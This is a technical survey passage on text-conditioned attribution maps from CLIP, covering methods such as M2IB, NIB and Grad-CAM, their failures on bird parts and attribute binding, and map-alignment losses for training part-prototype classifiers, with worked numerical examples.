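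IBA needs a class label. In the multi-modal information bottleneck (M2IB), Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replaced the label with a text. For one image x and one text, M2IB looks for the mask λ that maximises

E[cos(e, g(z))] − β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)), where z = λ ⊙ f(x) + σ(1 − λ) ⊙ ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

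- f(x) is the output of a chosen layer of CLIP's image encoder, with several hundred numbers for each patch.
- λ is a list of the same length with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
- ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and σ is its scale. An entry with λ = 1 passes unchanged, and one with λ = 0 becomes pure noise.
- z is the masked output, g is the rest of the image encoder, which turns z into an image vector, and e is the vector of the text.
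- E is the average over many draws of the noise.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of z for this image, p(z | x), is from the standard noise N(0, I).
- β is the price of letting information through.

Only λ changes during this procedure, and CLIP's own weights stay fixed.

The first term rewards a mask that keeps the image similar to the text, and the second penalises everything the mask lets through. In the underlying theory, both terms stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The ideal mask keeps what the features reveal about the text and discards the rest of what they reveal about the image. Neither amount can be computed exactly, so the KL term is used as an upper bound on the information about the image. For the text, Wang and colleagues assume that its vector is normally distributed around g(z). The squared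 distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so under this assumption a higher cosine means a more probable text. The map therefore marks as relevant whatever raises CLIP's similarity score, and faults in that score affect the map too.

The penalty is easiest to see for a single entry with feature value 1 and noise scale 1. Its masked value has mean λ and standard deviation 1 − λ, which gives

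KL = ½[λ² + (1 − λ)² − 1] − ln(1 − λ)

The penalty is 0 at λ = 0, about 0.44 at λ = 0.5 and about 2.21 at λ = 0.9. If β is 0.1, opening the mask from 0 to 0.9 adds a weighted penalty of about 0.22, so it improves the objective only if the similarity to the text rises by more than that. The penalty grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so the mask never opens completely. Most of the penalty comes from removing the noise, and a feature with value 0 would still have a penalty of about 1.81 at λ = 0.9.

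A rise of 0.22 would be very large for CLIP, where a difference of 0.05 can determine the predicted class. But a real mask has tens of thousands of entries that together raise the similarity. Schulz and colleagues therefore set β relative to the number of entries, k, and recommend values around 10/k for their classifiers. The example illustrates the trade-off, but in practice the threshold for a single entry is far lower.

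IBA starts with an almost open mask (λ ≈ 0.993) and takes ten optimisation steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise. It then sums the KL values of all entries at each position and enlarges the resulting grid to the image's size. With the same training set-up, Wang and colleagues report 100 runs of the network and 1.2 seconds per image-text pair. At that speed, processing one phrase for each of CUB's 11,788 photographs would take about four hours, and twelve phrases for each about two days.

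According to Schulz and colleagues, a region with a score of zero is not necessary for the result, but the network may still use it when there is no noise. If several regions provide the same evidence, the mask may keep only one. For example, given the phrase "red plumage" and an image of a male cardinal, it could keep the breast and drop the back, although both are red.

### How M2IB performed

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on two datasets: Conceptual Captions, which pairs web images with captions, and MS-CXR, which pairs chest X-rays with written findings and boxes around the regions they describe. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP for the web images and a version fine-tuned on radiology data for the X-rays. They also showed example maps for other medical images and satellite photographs.

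Wang and colleagues tested localisation only on the X-rays. They kept the parts of each map above a 75 per cent threshold and divided the area shared with the boxes by the area covered by either. M2IB averaged 22.59 per cent, an attention-based method by Chefer and colleagues 21.65, a plain gradient map 21.6 and Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, 5.56. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring against boxes underestimates maps that follow an object's shape, and that the radiology model may have learned only a coarse link between findings and places. M2IB's lead over the plain gradient map is about one percentage point, and the test did not measure whether M2IB can locate a bird's crown.

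The degradation tests check whether the map marks what CLIP uses. In two of them, Wang and colleagues multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the low-scoring areas, and recomputed its similarity to the text. On 2,000 web images, the average drop in similarity was 1.11 per cent for M2IB, 1.12 for RISE (which tries thousands of random masks) and 4.96 for Grad-CAM. The similarity rose for 41.55 per cent of the images with M2IB and for 37.41 per cent with the next-best method. In the third test, called ROAR+, they blanked out the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels, fine-tuned CLIP on the damaged images and measured how much its loss increased on intact ones. The increase was 10.59 per cent with M2IB's maps and 7.66 per cent with the next-best method's. M2IB also led all three tests on X-ray images, though other methods beat it on some of the tests that masked the text instead.

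M2IB is very sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of layer, β and σ², and the ROAR+ score on web images ranged from 5.63 to 12.72. They chose the combination by this score, using separate images, so M2IB was tuned for one of the tests it later won. They also found that its maps sometimes cover only a fraction of the object, such as part of a bridge. A smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, but adjusting β until the maps look right on birds selects for plausibility.

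A map can also look right without depending on the model. An edge detector, for instance, will outline any bird. The sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 tests for this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and seeing whether the map changes. M2IB's maps change under this check. When Schulz and colleagues ran it on IBA, randomising the last layer alone lowered the similarity between old and new maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, by contrast, produced much the same maps even after most of the network had been randomised.

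This check tests whether the map depends on the model, but a text-conditioned map should also depend on the text. As a text control, the builder can make maps of the same photograph for "red crown", "yellow legs" and a few random words. If the maps hardly differ, the phrase did not determine which region was highlighted. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the highlighted area follows the text, but these involve separate objects rather than parts of one object.

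### A bottleneck without noise or β

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that M2IB can give different maps of the same image on different runs because it samples noise, and that β strongly affects the result. They also point out that KL divergence is never negative, so M2IB cannot mark a region that counts against the text. In their example, it highlights a cat's face when the text is about a dog.

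Their narrowing information bottleneck (NIB) replaces the learned mask with a single number λ that scales the whole layer. The method closes the bottleneck gradually from λ = 1 to λ = 0 and records how much each position contributes to the change in similarity. The score of position i is

A(i) = Σ_c ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂z_ic) · f_ic dλ, with z = λ f(x)

where S is the similarity between image and text, c runs over the features at that position, and f_ic is the original value of a feature. There is no noise to sample and no β to set. This is essentially integrated gradients, an older attribution method, applied to a hidden layer. The scores of all positions add up to the difference between the similarity with the full features and the similarity with none. For example, if the similarity is 0.30 with the full features and 0.18 without them, the scores sum to 0.12, and a patch that makes the match worse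 gets a negative share.

NIB improves on M2IB for images, but only slightly. The drop in similarity after masking fell from 1.12 with M2IB to 0.94 with NIB on Conceptual Captions, from 1.16 to 0.90 on ImageNet, and from 1.47 to 1.45 on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. NIB was also 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast. Zhu and colleagues report larger gains, averaging 58.83 per cent, for maps over the words in the text, but these maps can't be used to place a prototype in an image. They describe NIB as consistently better than other methods, but RISE raised the similarity for slightly more ImageNet photographs (54 per cent against 53.1). Their main experiments did not test localisation.

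The same image and phrase always give the same map, which is a practical advantage for someone who needs thousands of training maps. They still have to choose a layer. Zhu and colleagues use layer 9, which is much better for text, but layers 3 and 6 gave a smaller drop for images on all three datasets (0.69 and 0.78 on ImageNet, against 0.90 for layer 9). The earlier layers are therefore worth trying for a builder who only needs image maps.

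### Gradients, patch similarity and part segmentation

Grad-CAM is simpler than either bottleneck. It takes the feature maps of a late layer and computes how much a small change in each feature would change the image-text similarity. It averages these gradients over all positions to get one weight per feature, then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only positive totals. Each phrase requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. But a feature that responds to red gets the same weight everywhere, so the map for "red crown" can also highlight a red bill.

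Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which partly explains its poor results on CLIP. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-50, 46.5 per cent of Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixels fell inside the object's box, compared with 62.0 per cent for IBA and 16.7 per cent for random scores. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) explains that CLIP's transformer versions, by contrast, use only one vector from the last layer in training, the class token, which collects information from all patches. The final patch vectors do not affect the similarity score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. *Grad-ECLIP* derives a gradient map for this architecture.

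Direct patch-text similarity projects each final patch vector into the shared space and computes its cosine similarity to the text, without an attribution step. The image encoder runs once for any number of phrases, and each new phrase needs only one multiplication per patch, so this option takes by far the least computation. However, it relies on patch vectors that CLIP never trained to match text. Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MAVISEG*, describe these vectors as semantically correct but spatially blurred. Common repairs change the attention step of the last block so that patches stop mixing with the whole image, or take object shapes from a second model. Even with such repairs, *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2024) reports coarse boundaries and missed small objects, such as a distant traffic sign.

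A third option is a segmentation model that takes the name of a part and outlines it. VLPart, which *CALICO* (2024) describes, learns to match its predicted masks with CLIP's text vectors. *LangHOPS* (Miao, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) first segments the whole object, then uses a multimodal language model to find the requested parts within it. It improved average precision, a standard segmentation score, by 4.8 points over earlier methods on a dataset it was not trained on.

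| Source of the map | Work for each image | Grid for an image of 224 × 224 pixels | Human part masks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2IB | About 100 runs per phrase | 7 × 7 with ViT-B/32 | No |
| NIB | About 10 gradient steps per phrase | 7 × 7 with ViT-B/32 | No |
| Grad-CAM | One run forward and one backward per phrase | 7 × 7 with ViT-B/32 | No |
| Patch-text similarity | One run for all phrases | 7 × 7 with ViT-B/32 | No |
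| Part segmentation (*LangHOPS*) | One run of a much larger model | 56 × 56 | Yes |

In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a small bird's crown may fill less than one cell. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph makes it smoother but doesn't add detail. CLIP's ViT-B/16 version has four times as many cells but needs more computation per run.

Part segmentation produces the sharpest maps, but its models are trained on masks that people drew. A comparison with methods that use no part labels should mention this, even though the builder of a prototype network may not have to label any parts. The labels also determine what counts as a part. Miao and colleagues describe one dataset that divides a cat into details such as eyes, nose and ears, and another that divides it only into head, body, feet and tail. A model trained on the first does badly on the second. A model trained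 only on whole heads may outline the head when asked for the crown.

### When the map covers the whole bird

The most common failure is a map for "red crown" that highlights the entire bird. Low resolution is one cause, but there is evidence that CLIP's text vectors are also poor at picking out parts. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested whether the patch vectors on a part can be matched with the part's name. CLIP's text encoder did far worse at this than LLaVA, a system in which a language model takes CLIP's image features as input. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the text encoder, which is better at recognising whole objects than parts. If this is right, the image features contain information about the crown that is missed when they are compared with the text vector for "crown".

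Giving CLIP the exact region does not solve the problem. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Part Segmentation of 3D Human* (2025) supplied the true mask of each human body part and used CLIP only to name the part. CLIP still did badly, and its vectors for different body parts overlapped.

Models built for segmentation make similar mistakes with small parts. *SPIN* (2024) tested several of them on outlining a bird's nostrils. None succeeded, and the closest attempts marked the beak. When prompted for a snake's eyes, most marked the head or much of the body. *Understanding Multi-Granularity for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2024) found that models miss small and rare parts, including beaks and legs. These errors matter because bird descriptions often mention beaks and legs, though the results are two years old and newer models may do better.

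A builder can detect this error by making a second map for the word "bird". If the two maps are nearly the same, the phrase located the bird rather than the part. The wording may be the cause, since "a bird with a red crown" also mentions a bird, so the builder could try "a red crown" alone. More specific text can also help. *Self-Calibrated CLIP* gives examples in which "Skiing Person" produced a better mask than "Person", though these again concern whole objects.

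### When the adjective gets lost

CLIP also has trouble connecting an adjective with the right noun. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in 2023 that it often behaves like a bag-of-words model, treating a caption as an unordered set of concepts. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it may score "a blue square and an orange triangle" almost the same as the correct caption.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated this test on three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly in 50 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

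They then looked for the missing information in each encoder separately. For each object, such as a cube, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour or another attribute from CLIP's vector for the whole scene, and tested it on combinations it had not seen. The classifiers were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time with image vectors and at least 99 per cent with text vectors. Both vectors contain information about which object is red, but the cosine similarity between them depends little on it. CLIP can learn to match images with captions without this information, because a photograph and a random caption from the same batch usually differ in the objects they contain.

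This matters for maps because Grad-CAM, patch similarity and the two bottlenecks all depend on that cosine. If a bird has a red crown and a white belly, the word "red" may raise the score without being tied to "crown", and the map can highlight any red area or ignore the colour. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used separate objects rather than parts of one animal, but it fits the result that CLIP classified CUB birds equally well with another species' description.

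Koishigarina and colleagues also found a partial repair that leaves CLIP unchanged and requires training only a matrix A, which multiplies the text vector e. They trained A on correct and scrambled captions. Accuracy on one of the synthetic sets rose from 58 to 95 per cent. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62 to 74 per cent, with a slight loss in ordinary classification. M2IB needs only a text vector, so one could give it Ae in place of e. Koishigarina and colleagues did not make maps, so it is unknown whether this would shift the region mapped for "red" to the right part of a bird.

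Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that SigLIP models, relatives of CLIP trained with a different loss, consistently beat standard CLIP models but still fail to bind attributes reliably. Realistic backgrounds make colours harder to bind because they add competing colours. *CompoSET* (2026) includes six measures on which guessing would score 16.7 per cent. The original CLIP ViT-B/32 beat chance on one, and the largest SigLIP 2 model did so on three. In one setting of *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 scored 33.73 per cent when it handled the elements of a scene independently and 18.89 per cent when it had to combine them.

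Training CLIP to make such distinctions can help. In the same setting, CE-CLIP, which was trained this way, did better jointly than independently. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes a training method that mainly strengthens the link between attributes and objects. A model of this kind is probably a better source of maps than standard CLIP, but a builder should still test it on pairs such as "red crown, white belly" and "white crown, red belly".

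### Right place, wrong concept

A map can locate an object correctly but assign it to the wrong concept, as when a model described by Chakraborty and colleagues finds a horse but scores it as a cow. They work with image generators instead of CLIP, but the cause they identify applies to both kinds of model. If the vectors of two words are nearly parallel, each patch gets nearly the same score for both words, however different the objects look. To address this, they average the features of each concept's highest-scoring patches from a pool of unlabelled images, and compare new patches with this average as well as with the word. Since the original scorer chooses the patches, the average could include patches of the wrong concept if the scorer confuses the two often enough.

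*Understanding Multi-Granularity for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* reports a version of this error in part segmentation, where models label a dog's leg as a cat's leg.

A text-conditioned map therefore gives a prototype only a location. Suppose the maps for "red crown" and "yellow crown" both highlight the crown of a red-crowned bird. A training loss that compares the prototype's activation map with either one will give the same result, so the word "red" has no effect on training and the prototype cannot learn about colour from the loss.

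Comparing scores between phrases can reveal when a map reflects a body part but not its colour. If "yellow crown" matches the photograph about as well as "red crown", the builder should treat the map as evidence about the crown and omit the colour from any caption based on the map.

### The map explains CLIP

Attribution maps have no known correct answer. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive whose map highlights the railway tracks. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may recognise locomotives by the tracks. Similarly, if CLIP matches woodpecker phrases partly because of the tree trunk, an accurate map of CLIP will highlight bark.

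Such a map would do well in the degradation tests, because removing the bark would lower CLIP's score. But using it as a training target would be harmful, since it would pull a prototype towards the bark and then label it "red crown". Training prototypes requires a map that finds the part on the bird, while faithfulness to CLIP is what matters for auditing CLIP. A part segmenter may therefore be the better source for training, even though it does not explain CLIP's score. On CUB, a builder can use the keypoints to measure how often a map's peak lies on the named part, and should do so before training with the maps. M2IB and NIB were evaluated mainly on faithfulness to CLIP.

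None of these maps explains the classifier that will be trained with them. *PRISM*, for example, guides its prototypes with information-theoretic maps that come from a vision-language model, not from the prototypes. The sanity check of replacing all the classifier's weights with random numbers would not change a map computed from a separate, fixed CLIP model. It would therefore be a mistake to show a user that map as the reason for a decision, even if it fits the bird well. The explanation has to use the prototype's own activation map, which may not resemble its target even after training.

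## Training prototypes to activate where the text points

A text-conditioned map changes a classifier only if it is part of the training loss. Map alignment compares this map with the regions the classifier uses and penalises the difference. Researchers first used it to try to stop ordinary classifiers from recognising birds by their background, which is an easier problem than finding a bird's crown.

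### Keeping a classifier off the background

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, introduced a method called GALS. It starts from a short description of the task, such as "a photo of a bird". For every training image, CLIP and Grad-CAM produce a 7 × 7 map of the regions that match the description, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The classifier, a ResNet-50, then trains on the class labels with one extra term in its loss:

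L = L_class + (λ/m) Σ |∂y/∂x_p| · (1 − t_p)

L_class is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, m is the number of images in the batch, and the sum runs over all their pixels. The derivative measures how much the classifier's output y would change if pixel x_p changed slightly. The text map's value at that pixel, t_p, lies between 0 and 1. The loss penalizes sensitivity to a pixel fully where t_p is 0 and not at all where it is 1. The weight λ scales this penalty.

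The description only separates the bird from the rest of the image. Within the highlighted region, the class labels determine which features the network learns. This approach suits tasks where CLIP can locate a bird but can't reliably distinguish a "landbird" from a "waterbird".

Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on that task using the Waterbirds dataset. Its makers cut birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. In Waterbirds-95%, about 95 per cent of the training birds have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Waterbirds-100% has no such training images. The test images show each class equally often on land and on water.

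| Classifier | Waterbirds-95%, worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds-95%, peak on the bird (%) | Waterbirds-100%, worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds-100%, peak on the bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 73.07 | 59.98 | 34.31 | 46.48 |
| ResNet-50 with extra weight on the rarer class | 73.66 | 59.42 | 34.82 | 26.34 |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.03 | 51.73 | 41.56 | 25.96 |
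| GALS | 76.54 | 69.38 | 56.71 | 59.27 |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, usually waterbirds on land. "Peak on the bird" is the share of images in which the highest point of the classifier's RISE map falls on the bird. The Attention Branch Network learns its own attention map without text.

GALS did best in every column. On Waterbirds-100%, it reached 56.71 per cent on its worst group, compared with 43.46 per cent for CLIP, so the classifier learned distinctions that CLIP, the source of its maps, could not make. Its worst-group accuracy was still not much better than guessing between two classes.

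The table also shows that one network can classify more accurately than another while its maps locate the object less accurately. On Waterbirds-100%, the Attention Branch Network had better worst-group accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, although its maps peaked on the bird much less often. A similar mismatch appeared when Petryk and colleagues classified people in photographs as men or women, with guidance from "a photo of a person". The maps of GALS and the Attention Branch Network peaked on the person almost equally often (62.6 and 62.7 per cent), yet GALS recognised 74.2 per cent of the women and the Attention Branch Network 68.8 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised fewer women than GALS (66.8 per cent) but more men (83.6 against 79.8 per cent), so part of GALS's gain in fairness came from more errors on men.

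One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the text. In the Waterbirds-100% training set, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the labels fit bird classification and background classification equally well. Petryk and colleagues kept the images and labels but replaced "bird" in the description with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", then tested whether the network could classify the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 7.32 percentage points above the ordinary network's 72.90 per cent. The choice of description therefore helped determine which of the two tasks the network learned.

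This is good evidence that the text matters for separating a bird from the scenery, but little evidence that it matters for separating a crown from a throat. Petryk and colleagues also did not test random words or a fixed map of the centre of the image, where many photographed birds are, so some of the gain on birds might be possible without a description.

They report two limits that also apply to prototypes. When CLIP's map misses the bird, the classifier keeps using the background. The method also works only if the misleading and useful features occupy different pixels, so it could not, for example, stop an age-estimation network from using people's race.

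### Matching the map directly

GALS penalises evidence outside the highlighted region but doesn't require the classifier to use all of the region. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, instead trained a small network to reproduce the text map. Their loss is

L_map = Σ s_p log(s_p / t_p)

where s is the classifier's own map for the correct class and t is the text map, both scaled to sum to 1. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here between two maps, and it is zero when they are identical. The text maps come from WeCLIP+, a segmentation system built on CLIP, with the prompt "digit". Training uses only this loss for the first 11 or 13 of 30 epochs (passes through the training images) and then adds the classification loss.

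The two test datasets contain handwritten digits with a deliberate shortcut. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch at the edge of the image reveals the class. An ordinary network reached 52.8 per cent accuracy on test images, and map alignment raised this to 96.19 per cent, slightly below three methods that use human annotations (97.2 to 99.0 per cent). In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the test images swap these colours between digits. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, far below chance, because it relied on colour. Map alignment reached 64.88 per cent, compared with 50.93 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison.

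ColoredMNIST is the more informative case for grounding prototypes because a digit's colour and shape lie on the same pixels, so a map of the digit cannot favour one over the other. Yang and colleagues therefore edited the maps before training, replacing the filled digit with a thin band along its outline to push the network towards shape. This edit supplied information that the word "digit" did not. They don't report accuracy without the edit, so the contribution of the text is unclear. For DecoyMNIST, they gave WeCLIP+ background prompts that included "corner patch". This prompt names the shortcut, so writing it required knowing about the shortcut in advance.

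### PRISM

*PRISM*, published by Yu and Yang in 2026, applies map alignment to part prototypes, each belonging to one class. An attribution method based on information theory maps the image regions that matter for a description, and a training objective aligns these maps with the prototypes' activation maps. A compactness constraint encourages each prototype to activate on a specific region that does not overlap with those of the other prototypes.

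PRISM's attribution step sounds like the information bottlenecks of the previous section, but the abstract does not name the method. The abstract reports better classification on fine-grained benchmarks, which are datasets of similar classes such as bird species, and describes the explanations as faithful. These claims cannot be weighed as measurements because the abstract gives no formulas, dataset names, accuracies, interpretability scores or ablations (repeats of an experiment with one component removed).

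According to the abstract, PRISM anchors its prototypes "without requiring explicit concept modeling". This suggests that the map links a prototype to the phrase "red crown", so no separate unit in the model has to represent redness or crowns.

A fair test of PRISM would also need to rule out the backbone as the source of any improvement. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) trained two copies of the same image encoder, one to classify images and the other to caption them. Even without an alignment loss, the captioning copy relied more on regions around annotated keypoints and less on the background. If a prototype network with map alignment starts from a backbone trained on text, its baseline should start from the same backbone.

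### A worked example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches and the bird's crown lies in the first. The text map for "red crown" is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Prototype A has the activation map (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and prototype B has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). As an illustration, a simple alignment loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the text map and a prototype's activation map. PRISM's loss may differ.

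For prototype A, the dot product with the text map is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The lengths of the two maps are about 0.721 and 0.648, so the cosine similarity is 0.46 / (0.721 × 0.648) ≈ 0.98 and the loss is about 0.02. For prototype B, the cosine similarity is 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31 and the loss is about 0.69. Training will therefore change B, or the filters that produce the patch vectors, until B activates more strongly on the first patch. The loss of Yang and colleagues is also lower for A, at about 0.05, than for B, at about 1.17.

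The cosine ignores the overall magnitude of a map. A prototype with scores of (6, 2, 1, 1) gets the same loss as one with scores a hundred times smaller, so a low loss does not mean the crown is visible. If a branch hides the crown, the loss still rewards the prototype for activating wherever the text map is highest. Scaling the maps to sum to 1, as the Kullback–Leibler version requires, also removes their overall magnitude.

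A matching loss also rewards a prototype for copying the blur of its target. A prototype that activates only on the first patch, with the map (1, 0, 0, 0), has a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.97, slightly worse than A. GALS's penalty would favour the sharper map. Petryk and colleagues compared the two approaches in some of their variants and found that penalising activation outside the text map worked slightly better than matching it.

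### The location-only limit

Suppose two prototypes both have the map (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), but one responds to the red colour of the crown and the other to the texture of its feathers. Their alignment losses are identical because the loss depends only on the four activation values. Map alignment can therefore train a prototype to activate in a certain place, but it does not determine which property activates it.

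The loss can even favour the wrong property. Suppose the fourth patch contains a red berry. The colour prototype now responds to both the crown and the berry, with the map (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), while the texture prototype still has (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If the text map stays on the crown, the colour prototype's cosine similarity to it falls to about 0.81 and the texture prototype's remains at 0.98, so the loss favours the texture prototype even though the phrase "red crown" specifies a colour.

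The classification loss might correct this. If two species differ only in crown colour, a prototype that ignores colour cannot separate them, so training will favour one that uses it. But the prototype would then learn colour because of the class labels, and would do so even if the phrase were "pointed crown". If the species also differ in crown texture, a prototype that uses either property can separate them.

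In principle, map alignment could also convey colour if training included birds for which the phrase is false. For a brown-crowned female, the map for "red crown" should be low everywhere, so the loss would penalise a texture prototype that activated on her crown. The loss would have to preserve the overall level of the maps, and the vision-language model would have to score "red crown" clearly lower for brown crowns than for red ones. The second condition is hard to meet because CLIP often fails to tie an adjective to its noun.

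Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, address the missing property more directly in a concept bottleneck model. They define each concept as a part paired with an attribute, so two head shapes are separate concepts even though both belong to the same place. Another attempt to add the property uses text anchors, which pull the prototype vector itself towards a description.

### Evidence from outside the patch

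Even the claim about location is weaker than a heat map suggests, because in a deep network the vector for one patch depends on a much larger area of the image. *ProtoMask* (2025) points out that this area often covers the whole image, so changing a region that the heat map marks as unimportant can still change the prototype's score.

The network can reduce its map-alignment loss in two ways. It can start using the crown, or it can keep using the wing or the background and move that information into the patch vector at the crown. Both produce the same activation map. No study described here measures how often the second happens, but a heavily weighted alignment loss encourages it.

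One result from Petryk and colleagues is consistent with this concern. They also tried supervising a Grad-CAM map from the classifier's last layer, which resembles supervising a prototype's activation map. With the same CLIP maps, this variant reached 84.44 per cent on the Waterbirds-95% validation images, while the penalty on pixel sensitivity reached 87.26 per cent. With maps from another CLIP version, the gap was only about one point. The two penalties also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that information moved between patches.

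A builder could apply GALS's penalty to each prototype by computing how sensitive its similarity score is to every pixel and penalising sensitivity outside the text map. This adds computation to each training step and limits only the effect of small pixel changes. *ProtoMask* uses segmentation masks to cut the image into separate views, so that a prototype receives only a small part of the image. This gives much stronger grounds for saying where the evidence came from, although the question remains open.

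### Small and separate prototypes

Alignment alone doesn't stop prototypes from spreading or duplicating each other. In the four-patch example, a prototype that activates equally everywhere has a cosine similarity of about 0.69 with the text map, far better than B's 0.31. A prototype that starts in the wrong place can therefore reduce its loss considerably by covering the whole bird. Duplication is a known weakness of prototype networks. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe that the prototypes in these networks usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts.

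PRISM's compactness constraint addresses both problems. Its abstract does not say how, but Zhu, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoLIP*, give explicit formulas for a related system that scores how well an image matches a sentence. For activation maps M and M′ that each sum to 1 over N patches, they define

area(M) = (1/N) exp(−Σ M_n log M_n)

overlap(M, M′) = Σ min(M_n, M′_n)

The area is 1 when activation is spread evenly and 1/N when it is all on one patch. With four patches, prototype A's map has an area of about 0.74, compared with 0.25 for a single-patch map. The overlap is 1 for two identical maps and 0.4 for A and B. ProtoLIP's loss adds the square of any excess in area or overlap above a chosen threshold, so it doesn't penalize areas or overlaps that are already small enough.

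These penalties can conflict with map alignment. "Red crown" and "pointed crest" describe the same part of a cardinal, so both text maps may be (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If two prototypes match these maps perfectly, the prototypes' overlap is 1. Moving the second prototype to B's map reduces the overlap to 0.4 but raises its alignment loss from 0 to 0.69. With a strong enough overlap penalty, one of the prototypes will end up on a part that its phrase does not describe. The conflict is worse on a 7 × 7 grid, where a small bird's crown, eye and bill may share one cell.

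ProtoLIP reduces this problem by grouping prototypes into families such as humans, vehicles and animals, and penalising overlap only between families. The same approach could work for birds, with one family per body part. Prototypes for the crown's colour and shape could then share a patch without penalty, but prototypes for the crown and the belly could not.

A compact map can still be wrong. A prototype that activates on one small piece of bark satisfies both penalties, and a viewer may find its map more convincing than a diffuse one.

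### One map per class or one per phrase

The option that takes the least work is to make one map for each image from a description of its whole class. But a full description of a cardinal mentions most of the bird, so the map will cover most of the bird, and every cardinal prototype will have the same target.

With class-level maps, a matching loss penalises prototypes for being specific. Suppose the bird fills the first three patches and the class map is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). A prototype with exactly that map has a loss of 0, while one that activates mainly on the crown, with the map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), has a loss of about 0.27. Training will then tend to collapse all the prototypes onto the whole bird, and the compactness constraint will work against the alignment loss. A penalty like GALS's avoids this. If the text map is 1 on the bird and 0 on the background, both prototypes put 0.1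 of their activation outside the bird and receive the same penalty. A builder who has only class-level maps should therefore penalise activation outside them and let the other losses determine which part each prototype represents.

A separate map for each phrase gives each part its own target. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), which explains existing classifiers with named concepts, uses 25 phrases per class and makes a CLIP similarity map for each phrase. To locate a phrase, it places a small red circle at each grid position in turn and recomputes the similarity. The red marker is an awkward choice for phrases such as "red crown", because its own color could affect the similarity.

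With 25 phrases per photograph, CUB's 11,788 photographs need almost 300,000 maps. At 7 × 7, the maps contain only about 14 million numbers in total, but storing them at the full 224 × 224 pixels takes 1,024 times as much space. Yang and colleagues list the storage of precomputed maps as a limitation of their own method. The more serious risk is that CLIP highlights the whole bird for every phrase, which would make all 25 maps for a photograph the same target.

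### Which prototype gets which phrase

With several phrase maps, the loss also needs a rule for pairing prototypes with phrases. A simple rule is to pair each prototype with the phrase it matches best, but this may leave some phrases without a prototype. Suppose the crown's map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the belly's is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). Prototype A matches the crown best. A third prototype, C, with the map (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the crown and 0.65 with the belly, so it is also paired with the crown. Both prototypes then move towards the crown's patch, and no prototype learns the belly.

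One-to-one matching prevents this by choosing the pairs with the lowest total loss. Pairing A with the crown and C with the belly gives a total loss of about 0.02 + 0.35 = 0.37, and the reverse gives about 0.66 + 0.08 = 0.73, so the algorithm assigns C to the belly. If it repeats the matching for every image, however, it may assign C to the belly in one photograph and the wing in the next. C's activation maps can then fit their targets well in each image even though no single phrase describes C across the dataset. Consistency scores can detect this because they measure whether a prototype falls on the same part in different images.

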